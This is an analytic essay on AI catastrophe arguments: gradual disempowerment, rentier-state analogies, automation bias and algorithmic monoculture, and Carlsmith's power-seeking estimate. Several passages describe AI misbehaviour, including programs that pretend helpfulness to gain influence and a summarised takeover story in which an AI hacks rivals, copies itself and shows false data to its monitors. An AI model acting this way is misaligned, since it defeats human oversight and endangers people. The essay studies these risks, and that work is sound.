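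People would correct the targets for a while. Christiano thinks this job would eventually become too hard for human reasoning alone, and people would hand it to AI that also pursues something easy to measure. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer.

A critic in the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* doubts that measurable targets influence decisions this much, because politicians ignore most of what economists recommend for raising gross domestic product, which is easy to measure. The reply is that human reasoning is now almost the only thing steering society, so its influence will shrink relative to AI's even if people also benefit. That may be true, but people with a smaller share of influence could still have enough to get what they want.

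Christiano's second scenario does involve something like a motive. Training searches through a huge number of possible programs and keeps those that perform well. A program that seeks influence may perform well because good performance wins it more influence. The drive objection applies here, and Boudry and Friederich could add that developers can breed such tendencies out. Christiano anticipated this reply, arguing that selecting systems that seem helpful also rewards those that only pretend to be. He doesn't know how often influence-seeking programs would arise, but his first scenario doesn't depend on them.

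Both scenarios assume that developers have failed at intent alignment, which means getting AI to try to do what its users want. Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

### What AI wants and what it can do

None of the six steps includes a claim about what AI wants. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorses the argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, points out that the AI systems need not be misaligned, disobey instructions, revolt or collude. But every step that involves AI depends on its competence, because the AI has to do a job well and cheaply enough to replace a person.

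The drive objection therefore doesn't weaken the argument, and may even strengthen it. Human workers have bargaining power partly because they have needs and wishes of their own. They go on strike, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Heylighen thinks developers and customers select AI for submissiveness. A ruthless employer or ruler would want to replace people with a submissive system that never strikes or refuses.

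The understanding objection matters only if poor understanding keeps AI uncompetitive, and AI can compete without being as good as a person. Suppose an insurer pays someone $50 to assess a claim, and the assessor makes a mistake on 2% of claims. If each mistake costs $500, the average cost per claim is $50 + 0.02 × $500 = $60. AI that costs $2 per claim and makes mistakes on 6% of claims brings the average to $2 + 0.06 × $500 = $32. The insurer saves money by switching, and saves even more if customers bear the cost of the mistakes.

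If each mistake costs $5,000, the human assessor costs $150 per claim on average and the AI costs $302, so the insurer keeps the human. An AI's poor understanding may therefore keep humans in charge of decisions where mistakes are expensive for whoever chooses the system. It is less likely to do so when decisions are routine or mistakes hurt someone else, and institutions may then delegate to AI that makes more errors.

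### If physical work stays human

The physical-reach and dependence objections have more force. As Richards and colleagues argued, AI can't keep running without human labour. If robots remain clumsy, companies and governments will still depend on the work of millions of people, who will be able to withhold it.

Manual workers' bargaining power depends partly on the labour market. If AI takes over the desk work in an economy with 60 desk workers and 40 manual workers, up to 100 people may compete for the 40 manual jobs, so employers can easily replace any one worker. But cheap planning could also create more manual work. If AI designs houses for almost nothing, more people can afford to build one, and bricklayers may be able to charge more.

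Manual workers could also keep their wages but lose influence over decisions. Software already directs many warehouse workers to their next shelf. If people did all the physical work in a country and AI made all the decisions, the country would still need its people, but their influence would come mainly from the threat to stop work. A researcher known as Davidad, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that difficulties with robotics put human extinction 10 to 20 years away, but that people could irrecoverably lose control within one to five years. These are one person's guesses, but they show why slow progress in robotics doesn't reassure everyone.

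Armies and police forces are a special case, because they can crush a strike. In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that such stories mislead readers into thinking that robot armies play no part. He thought AI would end up controlling the means of force, leaving people unable to fight back. Christiano agreed that robot armies are an important part of his second scenario, but he thought people would lose control before a robot army could defeat a united humanity. For instance, military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces do not carry it out. He did not consider robot armies a short-term concern in his first scenario.

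People could therefore still lose influence over decisions even if robotics advances slowly. The loss would be easier to reverse, though, because a government that relies on human soldiers and police has to worry about whether they will obey.

### Countries that live on oil

Oil-rich countries offer a rough test of what happens when a state needs less from its people. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on income from natural resources. The industry that produces this income often employs few citizens. The government also has less need to tax people, so it has less reason to bargain with them.

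In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross reported that oil states were 50% more likely to have autocratic rulers than countries without oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) had disputed that oil is the cause. It followed individual countries over long periods and found that dependence on oil or minerals did not generally make them less democratic. If this is right, many oil states are autocratic for reasons that predate their oil, and a state that needs its people less does not automatically take away their rights.

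Countries differ widely. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa per head after companies found oil there in the 1990s, but much of the population stayed poor under a president who has ruled since 1979. Kuwaitis have kept their living standards better than their political power. The state gives them public jobs, free health care and cheap fuel. The country has had an elected parliament for much of the time since the 1960s, but in 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution.

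Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. It puts its oil revenue into a public fund. This is the most encouraging case, but only a partial test, because the fund pays for only about a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget, and most of the budget still comes from taxes on people who work.

The oil states also suggest how much power people get from doing physical work, since people do the drilling, building and cleaning in all of them. In the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population and do most of the manual work. The economy would stop without them, but they can't vote, the law does not let them strike, and employers can recruit replacements abroad. In Iran in late 1978, by contrast, tens of thousands of striking oil workers cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million and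 helped bring down the Shah. They acted together, and the state depended on the oil they produced and could not quickly replace them.

If AI ran most of the economy but relied on human technicians to repair power stations and data centres, those technicians might have as much power as the Iranian oil workers. But most people would not be technicians, and would have to hope that the technicians used this power on their behalf. The dependence objection is therefore a good reason to expect some people to keep bargaining power, but a much weaker reason to expect people in general to keep it.

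The comparison with oil could understate or overstate how much influence people would lose. Even a rich oil state needs human soldiers, police officers and officials, and AI could replace some of them, so people might lose more influence than people in any oil state have lost. But many countries would begin such a change with working courts and elections, as Norway did.

### How far delegation has gone

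Companies have been using AI for more of their work, but that doesn't necessarily mean they are delegating decisions to it. A firm may use a chatbot only to draft emails. Even in the Ginkgo project, where GPT-5 designed thousands of experiments, people chose the problem and set the limits.

People can delegate a decision without losing influence over it. A manager who delegates work to an agent keeps control if they can switch it off and get the job done another way. How often people overrule such systems, and how hard it is for them to do so, would be a better test of whether they have kept control than how much they delegate.

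### Ownership and votes

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the main economic criticism. If AI does all the work, people will earn no wages, but some of them will still own the companies, land and computers. AI systems that own nothing and receive no pay can't take income away from these owners. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from newly built ones might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Competition also doesn't require AI to own property, because an investor can let AI manage all her money without checking on it and still keep the profit.

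Defenders of the thesis reply that ownership can become a formality. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors says he has very little idea what the companies he holds shares in are doing. The critic answers that such companies still mostly serve their shareholders, who seem happy to keep buying shares. This reply is strong as long as courts enforce property rights and AI systems can't hold property. The author expects the lack of AI rights to be the first safeguard to fail.

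Mowshowitz thinks the risk comes from efficiency. People will achieve more by giving an AI system money and freedom to act than by checking each decision, so over time more and more systems would operate without anyone really controlling them. He quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects checks and balances instead because AI systems in different countries and companies are unlikely to unite against people. Mowshowitz answers that the argument never assumed they would, and that checks and balances among AI systems need not protect people, just as those among people don't protect monkeys.

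People could also lose ground by spending their wealth while AI systems invest theirs. A participant in the LessWrong discussion quotes an example from Christiano. Suppose AI with goals of its own holds 1% of the world's resources and devotes all of it to gaining influence over the future, while people hold 99% and devote a tenth of that. The AI's share of that influence is then:

1 ÷ (1 + 0.1 × 99) ≈ 9%

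This is nine times its share of resources, but people still have about 91%. Christiano regards it as a one-time loss and thinks a majority might recover some of it, for example by taxing savers. The example assumes that the two sides differ only in how much they invest. If the AI also earned higher returns every year, its share would keep growing.

Voting is a second defence. The same critic asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues for AI gods. Probably nothing would, as long as elections are fair, voters know what is happening and the winner can get officials to carry out the promise. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all three conditions. Their case would be more convincing if they explained in detail how visibly hungry voters could keep losing elections.

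Both critics accept that AI could concentrate power among a few people. Most people own little capital and would depend on the goodwill of those who own a lot, much as Equatorial Guinea's citizens depend on those who control the oil money. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats this as a serious danger and disputes only that the owners would lose power too. Whether the owners keep or lose power might make little difference to most people, and neither outcome requires AI to have a body or drives.

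### Whether aligned AI would defend its users

If AI systems do what their users want, each person could have an adviser that warns them about losing influence and tells them how to prevent it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies this to the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. They could all ask truthful AI what was about to happen to them. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because anyone who breaks a promise can expect retaliation. The post estimates that all people losing power despite well-aligned AI is roughly a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

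The post also questions whether delegation is bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and a ten-year-old who insisted on making every big family decision would not be better off. Someone who hands a decision to a wiser adviser and gets what she wants has arguably gained control. But she can tell whether the adviser is serving her only if she can judge the results, and the results of many political decisions take decades to appear.

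One reply is that most AI systems will work for companies and ministries, so even a perfectly obedient one will serve an organisation whose interests differ from the public's. Another is that people have conflicting wishes. A participant in the LessWrong discussion proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences won't create wisdom they lack. For example, a man who wants to be healthy at 70 but doesn't want anyone to mention his drinking can get an obedient assistant that never mentions it. Developers could train assistants to mention it anyway, but they would then be deciding which of his wishes count.

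*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself describes a world in which even the elite might lose control. About 20 leading AI companies compete, along with several groups of countries. People decide it is fine for AI to use some resources for its own purposes, and they come to prefer assistants that play down long-term consequences. People who want the truth can still get it, but they are a shrinking minority, and they deploy less AI and start fewer companies. The AI is mildly misaligned but doesn't seek power. The story shows that this outcome is possible, but only if nearly everyone ignores good advice for years.

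### Whether people could turn back

A slow process gives people time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that society should leave most of the work on this problem until later, when people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. If everybody were losing power, everybody would have a strong reason to stop it. In his exchange with Christiano, Shulman similarly thinks that people with fairly well-aligned AI would quickly use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, including the kind that websites do when they manipulate people for clicks. If people had already lost the ability to do this, their disempowerment would become nearly complete. He therefore doubts that a half-disempowered society would last long.

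Companies today can return work to people after delegating it to AI. In 2024 the payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive said that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna started hiring people again.

Christiano thinks this option eventually disappears. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that people would at some point be unable to undo the changes because almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would oppose it, and most of them would by then be AI systems. He had argued in 2019 that a country that slowed down on its own would also fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

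Klarna could go back to human customer service because customers noticed that the service had got worse and plenty of people could still do the work. After using AI for 20 years, a tax authority might have no staff left who could assess a complicated return, and citizens might be unable to tell whether the software had assessed theirs correctly. The authority could still rebuild its staff's skills, but that would take years, and it would probably have to rely on the same software in the meantime.

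## Institutions that rely on AI without grounded understanding

The tax authority would be in worse trouble if its software also made mistakes that no official expected. Even if poor understanding keeps AI from carrying out a catastrophic plan, it becomes a danger when institutions let AI decide on benefits, loans or medical alerts. The argument runs:

1. AI has no grounded understanding of the things it writes about.
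2. It is still fluent, and right often enough for people to trust it.
3. Institutions therefore follow its advice or let it make decisions, partly because competitors do.
4. Because it lacks understanding, it fails in ways that staff don't expect and often don't notice.
5. Many institutions use the same model or similar ones, so they make the same mistakes at the same time.
6. Institutions therefore become fragile. They work well on most days but can fail together, with few people left who could spot the problem or do the work themselves.

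### Calculation and judgment

In the mid-1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

Weizenbaum thought AI might be possible but that computers should never make important decisions, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary of his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He distinguished deciding, which is calculation and can be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgment and draws on compassion and wisdom. A program can work out which tenant owes the most rent, for example, but whether to evict a family the week after a funeral is a choice. Weizenbaum also worried that large programs become incomprehensible.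 *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the work he wanted to keep from computers.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a similar distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do well "reckoning", and reserved "judgment" for careful thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. In his view, a system with judgment must care whether it gets the world right, and nothing matters to the systems we build. Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes his two fears, that people would rely on reckoning in situations that need judgment, and that people impressed by reckoning would come to expect only reckoning from each other.

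The computer scientist Abbe Mowshowitz (1977), in *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, had described something like the second fear in government offices. He argued that when an office brings in computers, policy questions become technical ones, and staff have fewer chances to use their own judgment.

Mitchell also quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden's short version of the drive objection, that robots won't take over "because they couldn't care less". The same indifference worries Smith, because an indifferent official is a bad person to put in charge of benefits.

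Weizenbaum's case is partly moral. He would have objected to a computer judge even if its verdicts were as accurate as a human's, so his argument gives no basis for predicting how often such a judge would be wrong, and the fragility argument needs that prediction.

### Mistakes that people don't expect

Melanie Mitchell gives a current version of the case in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). The title refers to the uneven abilities of AI systems, which can solve very hard problems and then fail at easy ones that look similar. In one test, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Newer models may well solve this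 problem, but that wouldn't let us predict where they will make their next odd mistake.

Mitchell points out that in people, one skill often predicts another. Supervisors depend on this. An accountant who handles a complicated merger correctly can probably add a column of expenses, so her manager checks the merger and skips the expenses. A jagged system may get the merger right and the expenses wrong, and the manager would miss the error. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, likewise expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that people don't recognise.

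Mitchell connects the jaggedness to what LLMs lack, including a body, a sense of self and concern about the consequences of their actions. This explanation is plausible but not established. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, propose instead that training data leave out mental functions that are hard to infer from behaviour, such as monitoring one's own thinking. If they are right, better data might reduce the failures even if AI has no body.

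She also claims less about danger than the essay's subtitle suggests ("The dangerous unknowns at the heart of LLMs"). She explains in *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"* that the journal chose that wording and that she had suggested "The Nature of AI's Intelligence".

### Trusting a system that makes mistakes

The argument seems weakest in its assumption that institutions would keep relying on a system whose mistakes they can see. People sometimes stop using an algorithm after watching it fail. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes this tendency, called algorithm aversion, which Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015. Dietvorst later found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. An employer could therefore overcome its staff's doubts by letting them adjust the scores, without improving the system.

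The aversion may also be weak. In an experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people made estimates and could revise them after seeing an AI recommendation. When the AI had just contradicted something they were nearly certain of, they revised their next estimate in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. The gap shrank to less than one percentage point after adjustment for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations.

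Doctors can ignore good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The opposite mistake is automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine and discounting evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that this bias persists with AI tools, although its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss a problem the machine did not flag.

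*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six cases and could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group's diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than that of the group with unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training helped.

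*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) helps explain when doctors defer to AI. In the study, 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI answers led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to change 23 right answers to wrong ones.

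In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctor kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the AI's sources seemed to the doctor to support its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, and a doctor who was already unsure may have been quicker to see support in a source. Still, the result suggests how a system can fail repeatedly without losing people's trust, because they reject its obvious mistakes but accept many that come with a plausible reference.

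Other studies find much less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong advice overturned a pathologist's correct judgment in about 7% of 560 assessments. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 32 readings (0.6% of the total) pathologists became less accurate after seeing its answer. Experiments that plant errors in half the cases measure how easily people can be misled, but they exaggerate how often a good system would mislead them.

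That reassurance depends on knowing how good the system is. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in one hospital network, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor sees one patient at a time and can't easily count the cases the program missed. So the assumption that institutions would rely on a failing system is more plausible than it seems, because much of the failure may be visible only to someone who collects the figures.

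### Losing the skill to check

Staff can catch a system's errors only while they can still do the work themselves. Sánchez found one study that measured whether doctors lose this ability. It covered 19 experienced specialists, at four Polish centres, who search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. They found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did *without* AI in the three months afterwards.

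The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop. It also can't show whether the loss lasts. But these doctors had long experience and only three months of exposure. New staff who learn the job with AI beside them may never acquire the skill and may not realise it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which fluent AI help left people feeling that they understood a subject well when they had learned the least.

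### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an error in decisions delegated to software can affect a whole benefit system, though the software was very simple and involved no AI. From 2015 the government compared the fortnightly income that people on benefits had reported with the yearly income in their tax records. Where the two didn't match, the software divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

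Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six months of the year, correctly reporting no income. The program would spread her earnings evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. It would then calculate that she had been overpaid in all 13 fortnights when she was out of work, and she would get a demand to repay the money.

Staff had previously asked employers for pay records in such cases. The new scheme left recipients of its letters to prove the debt wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Officials had handled about 20,000 cases a year, and by late 2016 the system was reportedly sending that many letters a week.

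Newspapers reported the errors from the end of 2016, and in 2017 members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge those rulings in court but kept using the method until late 2019. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023 and heard from the mothers of young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

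Robodebt is strong evidence that an institution will keep delegating to a system that visibly fails, at least when the mistakes save it money and fall on people with little power. It is weaker evidence about grounding. Any caseworker would have known that casual workers don't earn the same amount every fortnight, and the program could not take this into account. But senior officials knew it too and kept the program running, and a system with that information would not have changed their incentives.

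### One hundred agencies with one model

Robodebt was one mistaken rule in one department. If many institutions use the same AI model, a similar mistake could appear in all of them at once.

Suppose 100 agencies each assess the same million people, and each gets 1% of cases wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 agencies misjudge a given person is 0.01 to the power of 100, which is effectively zero. If all the agencies use one model that gives every agency the same answer about each person, they all misjudge the same 1%, or 10,000 people.

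One million decisions are wrong in both cases (1,000,000 × 100 × 0.01). With independent errors, about 63% of people suffer at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^100), but they can try another agency. With the shared model, 99% of people suffer none, but every agency makes the same mistake about the other 1%, so trying another doesn't help them. These mistakes are also harder to discover, because agencies that share a model never disagree. When independent agencies disagree about somebody, at least one of them must be wrong, and an auditor can investigate.

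Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with the first formal analysis, in 2021. They showed that even when a shared scoring rule looks like the best choice for each institution, everyone can be worse off overall than if the institutions had used less accurate but independent judgments.

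### How alike different models are

Agencies could avoid the problem by buying from different companies, but only if the companies' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four possible answers, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

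Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same type of job. If the firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case the firms were right not to interview them.

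There were also advantages in the simulation. When each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who found jobs liked them better if all the firms used a single model, because the same people received several offers and could choose. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, because those models' accuracy more than made up for the similarity of their errors.

Raghavan and Nikhil Garg, who worked on the 2025 comparison, have since questioned how much monoculture the tests show. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) points out that some questions are harder than others, so even unrelated models may get the same ones wrong. After the researchers adjusted for difficulty, most of the surplus agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

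However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard even if they aren't. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is correct. The same doubt affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions were strongly correlated (0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect). An event that surprises everybody will produce correlated errors among any forecasters.

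Knowing which explanation is right does not help a person whom every agency has turned away, but it matters a great deal for policy. If the cases are hard for everyone, human officials would have got many of them wrong too, and replacing the models with people would not help much.

### Reliability without grounding

A system can be reliable without understanding anything, as a pocket calculator is. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, 105,934 women had breast screening either with AI support or with the usual two human readers. The clinics found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI. The software had no experience of bodies or illness, and it worked because researchers had tested it on one narrow task and doctors could check what it flagged.

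This reply weakens the understanding objection. If AI can be reliable without grounding, then its lack of grounding doesn't guarantee that it would fail at a harmful plan. A sceptic can consistently answer that ungrounded AI is reliable only at narrow, well-tested tasks, and that a catastrophic plan is neither narrow nor testable. But public safety would then depend on institutions using AI only for narrow, well-tested tasks, and the hospitals that bought the sepsis program did so before the test was done.

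Human institutions also make correlated mistakes. For most of the twentieth century, doctors around the world blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, so a patient who sought several opinions could get the same wrong answer each time. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Real agencies share training and rules, so they are less independent than the agencies in the example.

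AI might spread errors faster and more widely. A medical error takes years to spread through textbooks, but a supplier can update a model in every agency overnight. No known failure of this kind has come close to a catastrophe. Robodebt did terrible harm to some families, but the courts, the tax office and the hospitals kept working, and the government repaid much of the money. A catastrophe would require a shared error in something people can't do without for long, such as payments or the power supply, and too few skilled staff to take over.

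A shared model could also be so much more accurate than people that using it is worth the risk. If it made mistakes in 0.1% of cases instead of 1%, the 100 agencies would make 100,000 wrong decisions instead of a million. All of those mistakes would fall on the same 1,000 people, and their prospects would depend on whether anyone at the agencies was still able, and allowed, to overrule the model.

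## How much of the estimated risk rests on autonomous physical takeover

Embodiment sceptics mainly dispute the claim that AI could kill or permanently overpower everyone. Some researchers put the chance of this at 10% or more. The objections could remove most of that risk if it comes mainly from AI seizing control with machines it runs itself, but they would change the estimate much less if most of the risk comes from other routes.

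### Takeovers that run through people

An AI could take control without any machines of its own. A dictator does almost none of the physical work of ruling, because soldiers, police and officials do it for him. An AI would be in a similar position if officials followed its instructions, whether they trusted it, feared it or didn't know where the instructions came from.

*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a LessWrong post from April 2023, tells a story of this kind in reply to people who say we could just turn the computer off. Skynet is the AI in the *Terminator* films, which fights people with armed robots. In the post, the takeover goes like this:

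1. An AI company comes to rely on an AI adviser that it doesn't understand, and keeps it secret to protect its lead over competitors.
2. The adviser hacks into rival companies and installs copies of itself in their systems.
3. It persuades one company to let it build useful robots. They are profitable, so businesses and armies adopt them over several years.
4. It shows false information to the experts who monitor it, as Stuxnet did to the technicians at Natanz.
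5. Once machines run the economy, it kills people with drones, a virus or both.

The first two steps require only persuasion and hacking. Robots appear in the third step, and people welcome them. According to the post, automating the economy would be harder than killing people, because an AI that killed its workers too early would be left with an economy that no longer ran. The physical-reach and dependence objections therefore apply to the end of the story, well after people have lost control. A commenter adds that the AI would need to automate only what it used itself, such as computers, transport, mining and weapons, and could ignore food and medicine.

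The story is only a sketch of what might be possible. It assumes a superhuman AI that wants to kill humanity, and the drive objection is that an AI would not want this. Any of the five steps could also fail.

Scenarios about engineered viruses also differ in whether a person or a machine does the physical work. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagines a superintelligent system tricking a person into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that it might use an automated laboratory instead. The physical-reach objection has some force against Soares's scenario, since the AI would have to get control of the laboratory, but little against Larsen's. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in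 microbiology, doubts that the virus would work, because making one takes the right parts in the right order at the right temperature, and one mistake can ruin it. His doubt applies to both scenarios.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists many ways a system might gain power. The system could hack into computers, rent computing capacity, earn or steal money, hire people, persuade or blackmail them, and influence politics. Automated factories, vehicles and weapons are only part of the list. Carlsmith also thinks a system could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling things people want.

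He doesn't assume that any of this would succeed. Large laboratories and factories are hard to hide, for example, and a skilled hacker still has to beat the defences in place at the time. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses an interview in which Yann LeCun makes a similar point about persuasion. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative messages, much as a spam filter does. If he is right, takeover through people becomes less likely, for a reason unrelated to whether AI has a body.

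### Chances to step in

A popular argument holds that people would have several opportunities to stop a dangerous AI before it could do its worst. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and reconstruct it from remarks by the psychologist Steven Pinker, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Richards and colleagues. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
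2. At these checkpoints, people decide whether to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and shut it down if it becomes a threat.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

Pinker's advice about a computer that could destroy the world is "don't build one". Schmidt suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI exterminating them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he considered AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.

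Swoboda and colleagues think that no checkpoint is reliable once a superintelligence has been built. By definition, it would be far better than people at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion. It could hack into a weapons facility, make money on financial markets, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. It might also become so integrated into power grids and payment systems that shutting it down would cause great damage.

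This reply is convincing about access and shutdown. It is weaker about the automated economy, because however well a superintelligence planned and persuaded, it would still need people to mine copper and repair chip factories, or to build machines that could. But the third step in *Stuxnet, not Skynet* shows how people might pass this checkpoint without noticing, since each new robot would look like a good investment.

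Swoboda and colleagues think the first checkpoint, whether to build the system, is more promising. Stopping a dangerous system there requires people to recognise the danger in advance and agree not to build it. Both are difficult, because models sometimes gain abilities nobody predicted and competing companies have reasons to play down the danger. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause work on their most powerful models for six months, and no leading company did.

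The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a small test of Schmidt's question. People did notice and intervene, but OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended. Carlsmith calls early incidents like this "warning shots" and expects them to help, though not necessarily enough. Training a system not to lie, for instance, may teach it to tell only lies that nobody will detect. He compares the problem to climate change, which countries still haven't solved even though a scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

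The argument also concerns only superintelligent AI. When someone misuses an existing model, the decision to build it has already been made.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith is unusual in showing how he reached his estimate. He considers one kind of catastrophe, in which power-seeking AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He breaks the argument for it into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column shows which embodiment objection, if correct, would lower each probability.

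| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Objection that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at tasks such as strategy, science or persuasion | 65% | Understanding |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | None directly |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build AI that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% | Drive |
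| Some systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Drive, and partly physical reach |
| This grows until nearly all people have permanently lost power | 40% | Physical reach and dependence |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

Multiplying the six gives the overall estimate:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no new values for the premises, so we can't tell which ones he had revised.

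Because the estimate is a product, reducing any one factor by 90% reduces the whole by 90%, to about 0.5%. A sceptic who is nearly certain that AI will have no motive to seek power could therefore dismiss most of this risk. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, gives a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on biology. She argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that useful systems may pursue goals only weakly. For example, an AI could make a supermarket chain more profitable by planning deliveries and forecasting sales, without looking for every possible way to raise profits, such as taking over the government.

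The physical-reach objection lowers the estimate less, because only some ways of gaining power need machines. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 40% probability in the fifth premise comes from takeovers that need AI-run machines. If the objection removes 90% of that half, the premise's probability falls to 22% (20% + 2%), and the overall estimate falls from about 5.1% to about 2.8%.

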